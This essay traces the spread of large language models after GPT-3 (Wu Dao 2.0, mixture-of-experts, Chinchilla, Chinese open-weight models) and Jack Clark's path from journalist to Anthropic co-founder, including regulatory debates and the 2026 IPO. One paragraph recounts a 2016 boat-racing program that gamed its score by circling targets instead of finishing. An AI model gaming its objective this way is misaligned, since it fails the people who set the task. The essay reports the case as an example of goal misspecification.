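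The argument about secrecy is the most doubtful. The models on EleutherAI's list came from well-funded companies and laboratories, so they show only that secrecy does not stop rich organisations. A small-time fraudster could not have trained GPT-3 but could download GPT-J. EleutherAI answered that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors would cause more than 99 percent of the harm and would get the technology anyway, but it offered no evidence for those figures. The research argument has held up better. For example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-J to find and change individual facts stored inside a model.

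Volunteers could also share the work of training. In *Import AI 255*, Clark described how 40 people used 91 of their own devices to train a Bengali language model. He imagined groups of strangers meeting online to train models for their own political purposes. In *Import AI 409*, Clark (2025) reported that the start-up Prime Intellect had begun a decentralised training run for a model with 32 billion parameters.

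### The announcement in Beijing

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0 at its annual conference on 1 June 2021. BAAI is a non-profit laboratory founded in 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the city of Beijing. According to VentureBeat, the city gave it 340 million yuan, about $53 million, in 2018 and 2019. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led the Wu Dao team of more than 100 researchers from several institutions. BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, compared the model to a power plant that would turn data into fuel for AI applications.

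Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported that Wu Dao had 1.75 trillion parameters, breaking the record of 1.6 trillion set by Google's Switch Transformer. It was trained on 4.9 terabytes of data, including about 2 terabytes of images, with the rest Chinese and English text. Du's *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (2021), the fullest account of the launch, described a model that wrote classical Chinese poems, captioned pictures and drew images from descriptions. BAAI said that parts of Wu Dao beat OpenAI's and Google's systems at matching images with text, and one part, CogView, beat OpenAI's image generator DALL-E.

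Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models, including CogView, which had 4 billion parameters. Ding and Xiao call Wu Dao 2.0 "overhyped", partly because reporters described it as a single system that could do everything from writing to predicting the shapes of proteins. The Wu Dao team published papers on several of the smaller models, but Ding and Xiao found none that clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

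In an interview for Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), Tang said his team had not compared Wu Dao with GPT-3 because it could not access OpenAI's service. The team had released more than 20 smaller models, but the public could not test the largest, which had made the headlines, because hosting it was too expensive. Chinese partner companies had copied that model onto hard disks.

### How a mixture of experts works

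Wu Dao reached its size through a mixture of experts. Models like GPT-3, which use all their parameters on every token, are called "dense". A mixture of experts replaces some layers of the network with a pool of smaller networks, the experts, and a gate that chooses among them. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, set out the procedure for each token:

1. The token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, x.
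2. The gate gives each expert a score for how well it suits x.
3. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores, where k is usually one or two. The others stay idle.
4. Each selected expert processes x.
5. The layer multiplies each result by that expert's score and adds the results together.

The output is y = Σ pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the result from expert i, pᵢ(x) is that expert's score, and the sum covers only the selected experts. Because the scores affect the output, training can improve the gate along with the experts.

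A layer that has 64 experts of 100 million parameters each and uses two experts per token would store 6.4 billion parameters but use only 200 million of them on any token. With 128 experts, it would store 12.8 billion and still use 200 million. The extra parameters add very little arithmetic, but they take up memory, and the chips have to send each token to wherever its experts are.

The gate may also send too many tokens to the same few experts. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) added a penalty for uneven use during training and limited how many tokens each expert could take. It sends each token to one expert. If 6,400 tokens arrive at 64 experts, an even share is 100 each, and a margin of 25 percent raises the limit to 125. If the gate sends 140 tokens to one expert, 15 of them skip the layer and continue unchanged. Usually fewer than 1 percent of tokens skipped the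 layer.

The idle parameters are still useful. Fedus and colleagues built a model with 128 experts that did the same amount of arithmetic per token as a small dense model. After 100,000 training steps, it predicted text almost as well as a larger dense model that processed examples less than half as fast. Adding experts therefore improved the model, but far less than the parameter count would suggest.

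Google's software for such models depended on its own chips. He, Tang and other colleagues wrote FastMoE to do the same job on ordinary GPUs and released it as open source. Their published tests used at most eight GPUs, and two GPUs together ran at half the speed of one because exchanging data took so long. In January 2022, *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) noted that results from large-scale training with FastMoE were still not available. The software was useful, but the only evidence that it worked at Wu Dao's scale came from the team itself.

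### What the parameter count meant

In 2022, Tang's research group, Tsinghua KEG, said that the largest Wu Dao model was a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters, extended with 480 experts. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many parameters were active at once. If each expert is the same size as the part of the dense model it replaced, that part has about 3.6 billion parameters, and the 480 experts account for nearly all of the model's 1.75 trillion. Each token would then use about 4.8 billion parameters with one expert, or 8.4 billion with two, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Wu Dao therefore probably used at most a twentieth as much computation per token as GPT-3, despite having ten times as many parameters.

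None of the four issues Clark published in June after the announcement mentions Wu Dao, although two discuss the questions it raised. In *Import AI 254*, Clark reported on a mixture-of-experts vision model from Google that could match the largest dense model with as little as half the computation. In *Import AI 255*, he summarised an analysis of parameter counts, which found that language models had started to double in size every four to eight months, compared with about every 18 months before. He thought the count was a coarse measure, citing Facebook's 12-trillion-parameter recommendation model, and added that fewer of the parameters "are doing stuff" in a mixture of experts than in a dense model. This last point is the main objection to the headlines about Wu Dao.

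VentureBeat, not Clark, presented Wu Dao 2.0 as the latest example of what he called model diffusion. The outlet reused remarks he had made about HyperCLOVA before the launch, and still described him as OpenAI's policy director, a job he had left in December 2020. The link was reasonable, since a state-backed Chinese model fits his description well.

### Chinchilla

Ten months later, DeepMind published a result that changed what people thought a large model needed. Its researchers used the same amount of computation to train two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, as Clark (2022) reported in *Import AI 290*. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and cost less to run. Training computation depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so a developer can trade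 one for the other.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| PanGu-α (2021) | 207 billion | 40 billion | 0.2 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 6 billion | 400 billion | 67 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

By this standard, Huawei would have done better to use the same computation to train a model with about 20 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. GPT-J, the smallest model in the table, had plenty of data for its size. The result also means that national models are harder to build for small languages. At 20 tokens per parameter, a billion Danish words would be enough only for a model with well under 100 million parameters, so a larger one has to learn mostly from other languages.

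Clark predicted that the finding would change how most developers trained large models. Ding and Xiao found that it slowed the race to build larger models in China.

### From Wu Dao to Kimi

Tang's group changed course before Chinchilla. In December 2021 it decided to build GLM-130B, a dense model in Chinese and English that anyone could download and run on a single server. Tsinghua KEG wrote that no organisation was willing to sponsor such a large project and give the result away. Most of the computing power eventually came from Zhipu.AI, a start-up founded by Tang's team. After two months of training on 768 GPUs, the model scored 44.8 percent on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above GPT-3.

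In April 2022, Clark read BAAI's long paper *A Roadmap for Big Model* as a "statement of intent" from well-resourced, government-linked researchers, and expected their models to spread more evenly through China than those of a private laboratory. The paper turned out to contain more than ten plagiarised sections, according to Ding and Xiao, and a start-up rescued the team's next large model. But Clark was right that the researchers would share their work widely.

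BAAI moved to smaller models with Wu Dao 3.0 in July 2023. Dilmegani's *Wu Dao 3.0* attributes the change partly to American restrictions on chip exports. Tang had told Eye on AI in January 2022 that a break with the United States would delay Chinese research "because we do not have powerful chips".

Zhilin Yang, who co-wrote the FastMoE paper, later founded the company Moonshot. On 3 December 2026, its Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with downloadable weights on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). In 2021 Clark had described countries making their own versions of an American model. Models now also spread from China to the United States, where companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, according to a congressional report covered by The Record in *US companies' use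 of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

Chips remain China's weak point. By April 2025 Huawei had trained a model on more than 8,000 of its Ascend chips, as Clark reported, about four times as many as it had used for PanGu. But Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Chinese laboratories have made up some of the difference by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for much of that use. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) said that Moonshot expects the time between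 its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

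## Jack Clark and the launch of Anthropic

While Clark was reporting on the spread of GPT-3-style models, he was also helping to start Anthropic, which would build large models of its own. He told readers about the company on 31 May 2021, in the same issue that covered HyperCLOVA.

### From reporter to policy director

Clark studied English literature and creative writing, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of him. He covered data centres and distributed systems (software that makes many computers work as one) for the technology site The Register before moving to Bloomberg in 2014. On the newsletter's Substack page, Clark says he was then "the world's only neural network reporter". A former editor remembered him pitching AI stories every few days in 2015, when few people cared about the subject. Clark (2025) recalls in *Import AI 431* that he became a worse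 journalist because he spent all his time printing out and reading research papers.

He left Bloomberg in the summer of 2016. Import AI probably began at about the same time, since it was weekly and reached issue 243 in April 2021. He soon joined OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, and rose to policy director. In December 2016 he and his colleague Dario Amodei published a blog post about a boat-racing game. OpenAI had trained a program to get a high score, and the program did so by circling over the same targets without finishing the race, while crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark was still using the example in 2025 to explain why it is hard to give an AI system the right goal.

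In December 2020, Clark, Amodei and several others left OpenAI. AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026) attributes the break to disagreements with OpenAI's leadership over how to build AI, and says Anthropic started four weeks later. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traces the disagreements to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which brought research into conflict with commercial interests.

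### A first round of $124 million

The public heard of the company on 28 May 2021, when Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. The sum was 6.5 times the average for a first major funding round, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021). Dario Amodei was chief executive and his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, was president. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined them.

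Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; James McClave of Infotech; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust. Steerable means that people can direct the system, interpretable means that researchers can work out how it reaches its answers, and robust means that it keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. The company also wanted to make more use of human feedback, which involves training a model to suit people's judgments of its outputs. Amodei expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term" and to deploy systems later.

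This plan committed Anthropic to the race that Clark was reporting on. Its staff had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. A company that wants to study the safety of the largest models has to train such models or get access to someone else's, and training them is very expensive.

### The notice in issue 251

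Clark gave the news one paragraph in the middle of the issue, under the heading "What I've been up to recently". He wrote that since leaving OpenAI he had been thinking about AI policy, how to measure and assess AI systems, and how to contribute to AI's development "in an increasingly multi-polar world". He had founded Anthropic with some of his "most treasured colleagues", and the company hoped to have more to share later in the year.

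The rest was a job advertisement. Clark wanted technical people who would measure Anthropic's systems and give governments more information about AI. He also invited readers with a "particularly crazy high-impact idea" about AI policy to email him.

Anthropic had not named Clark in its own announcement, which may be why VentureBeat was still using his old OpenAI title in June.

### A plan for governments to measure AI

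Three months after the notice, Clark published a detailed version of its second aim. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments regulate AI badly because they know too little about it and find out too late. Governments manage the economy with regular figures on inflation, but for AI they mostly called in experts when a problem came up. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded.

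The proposal calls for measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which means repeating the measurement over time. Speech recognition is one of the paper's examples. An agency records speakers with many regional accents, has people transcribe the recordings, and runs commercial products on them. If one product gets 5 percent of words wrong for one accent and 15 percent for another, the agency has measured a disparity. Repeating the test after every update shows whether the gap is closing, and publishing a ranking gives the makers a reason to close it.

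Two earlier audits had shown that such tests work. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems for analysing faces performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and also found large differences between groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such audits continuous rather than occasional.

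Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to monitor research before it became products. Officials could count publications by field and country, track scores on standard tests, and estimate how much data and computing power each project had used. For language models, they saw a direct relationship between computing power and the potential for both benefit and harm, so a government that knew who was using the most computing power could tell where the next powerful systems would come from. EU legislators later used computing power to set the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

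Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government would set up a measurement office that no policymaker listened to. They therefore recommended small pilot projects, each with a department that needed the answer. Their suggestions included:

- finding out whom existing datasets leave out, and paying for new data to fill the gaps;
- holding competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems;
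- tracking which economic tasks companies give to AI, to prepare for changes in employment;
- recording cases of harm across the country.

Outside researchers could do some of the work, but the government should set the aims and keep the core data and tools. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments had no means to deal with, lawmakers caught by surprise would pass hurried rules, and industry would pay for measurements that suited its own interests. They warned that under the Commission's proposal, companies might end up setting the standards by which they "mark their own work" unless governments were actively involved.

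The plan has a gap where it matters most for a company like Anthropic. Whittlestone and Clark said governments should test what any customer could buy and should not seek privileged access to companies' internal work. This makes the scheme cheap and easy for companies to accept. But a government that tests only products on sale cannot examine a powerful model before its release, and one that estimates computing power from published papers cannot do so for a company that stops publishing. The choice not to seek privileged access suited Dario Amodei's company. He was among the people Whittlestone and Clark thanked for discussions and comments on drafts, though that does not show that he influenced the choice.

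### A co-founder who reports on his rivals

Clark has a stake in much of what Import AI covers. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories compete with Anthropic, and new laws can raise its costs or those of its competitors. He had a similar conflict of interest before Anthropic, because for more than four years he wrote the newsletter while working for OpenAI, which made GPT-3, the model he compared many others to.

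Clark discloses the main facts well. Before asking readers to take part in the OECD project in issue 251, he told them that he co-chaired it. The notice about Anthropic came directly above the item on HyperCLOVA, so anyone reading in order learned of his new job before reading his views on a rival model. The newsletter's Substack page identifies him as a co-founder of Anthropic, and in issue 431 he writes of "my company" and "we" when he discusses its models.

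The timing in 2021 was less satisfactory. By AFP's account, Anthropic had existed since about January, so Clark wrote the first eight issues of the quarter as co-founder of an AI safety company that the public had not heard of. These issues covered the Commission's proposal, PanGu, and a Senate bill to fund AI safety research. He may have had good reasons to wait for the launch, but readers probably did not know of his interest in the company until he introduced it as news on 31 May.

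Readers also learn little about individual items from a general disclosure. In issue 431 Clark summarised a study that found 11 AI models much more likely than people to approve of a user's actions. He did not name the models, so his readers could not tell whether Anthropic's Claude was among them. The next item was about AI-designed proteins that evade the screening of DNA orders. Clark concluded that someone would have to build the "biggest AI model in the world" to check the orders. He may be right, but he did not point out that this would suit the few companies able to build such a model. His biography on the Substack page is also slanted. In it he calls OpenAI "an AI deployment company" and Anthropic "an AI safety and research company", although OpenAI described itself as a "research and deployment" company, as Tech Brew noted at Anthropic's launch.

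Readers can check Clark's summaries against the papers he links to, but a disclosure of his ties to Anthropic gives them no way to learn why he omitted something, such as Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. He may have found the evidence too thin or had no room for it, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was the reason.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 the objection came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI. Clark had shared *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, his speech from a conference in Berkeley, which he also printed in issue 431. He compared humanity to a child who turns on the light expecting to see a pile of clothes on a chair and finds a real creature. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running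 a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quoted him as blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of scaring lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt smaller firms. One line of the speech gives him some support, since Clark said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But Clark mostly asked for disclosure from his own company. He urged the public to "force us" to share economic data, to monitor for harm to mental health and children, and to publish details about misaligned systems.

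Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) gave the company's fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so the company had supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

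The exemption is a good answer in the case of SB 53, because a law that does not apply to small companies can hardly be a way to crush them. The point about customers is weaker because it covers only start-ups that build products on Claude. Those that train their own models are competitors, and Anthropic could gain from rules that held them back. The exemption also does not help large rivals, and a duty to publish safety protocols is less of a burden for a company that already publishes them, as Anthropic did.

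Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that the core of Sacks's claim was that talk of AI safety is a mere commercial tactic. Clark's record counts against this. He was writing about misbehaving AI systems in 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, and in 2021 he warned against industry capturing the EU's standards. But his sincerity does not show that the rules he favours are good, and he could sincerely prefer rules that happen to suit his company.

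Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, after he had left his White House post, as Fortune (2026) reported. By autumn Anthropic also faced criticism from people who wanted stricter rules. After the company's draft of a federal bill leaked, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The draft fits poorly with Sacks's picture of a company that promotes state laws, but writing a law that it will have to obey is a more obvious reason for concern about capture than the speech about creatures in the dark.

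### Anthropic and Clark in late 2026

Clark has been Anthropic's head of public benefit since 11 March 2026, when the company set up the Anthropic Institute under his leadership, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The institute combines three research teams, including one that studies AI-related cybersecurity risks and has used Claude to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company learns while building its most advanced systems. This continues the aim of the 2021 notice, but in their paper Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to collect the information with their own staff. The institute knows far more about Claude than an outside agency could learn by buying access, but Anthropic decides what the institute publishes.

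Clark still speaks about AI in the tone of his 2025 speech. In September 2026 he called slowing AI down a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). In such a problem, each company would lose by stopping alone, even if all would gain by stopping together. This is a serious argument for common rules, but it also gives Anthropic an excuse not to slow down by itself. In October he told economists and officials in Bangkok that the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction, had arrived.

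Anthropic's structure gives Clark a share of control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. On other matters put to shareholders, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely and could overrule the trust with the employees' support.

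Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion and nearly ten times the rate Amodei had given a year earlier. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). When Anthropic closed the offering two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), roughly 750 times the amount raised in the first round.

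字母榜 reported that Forbes had estimated Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September. If nearly all of it is Anthropic stock, a new law that changed the company's value by 1 percent would change his wealth by about $155 million.
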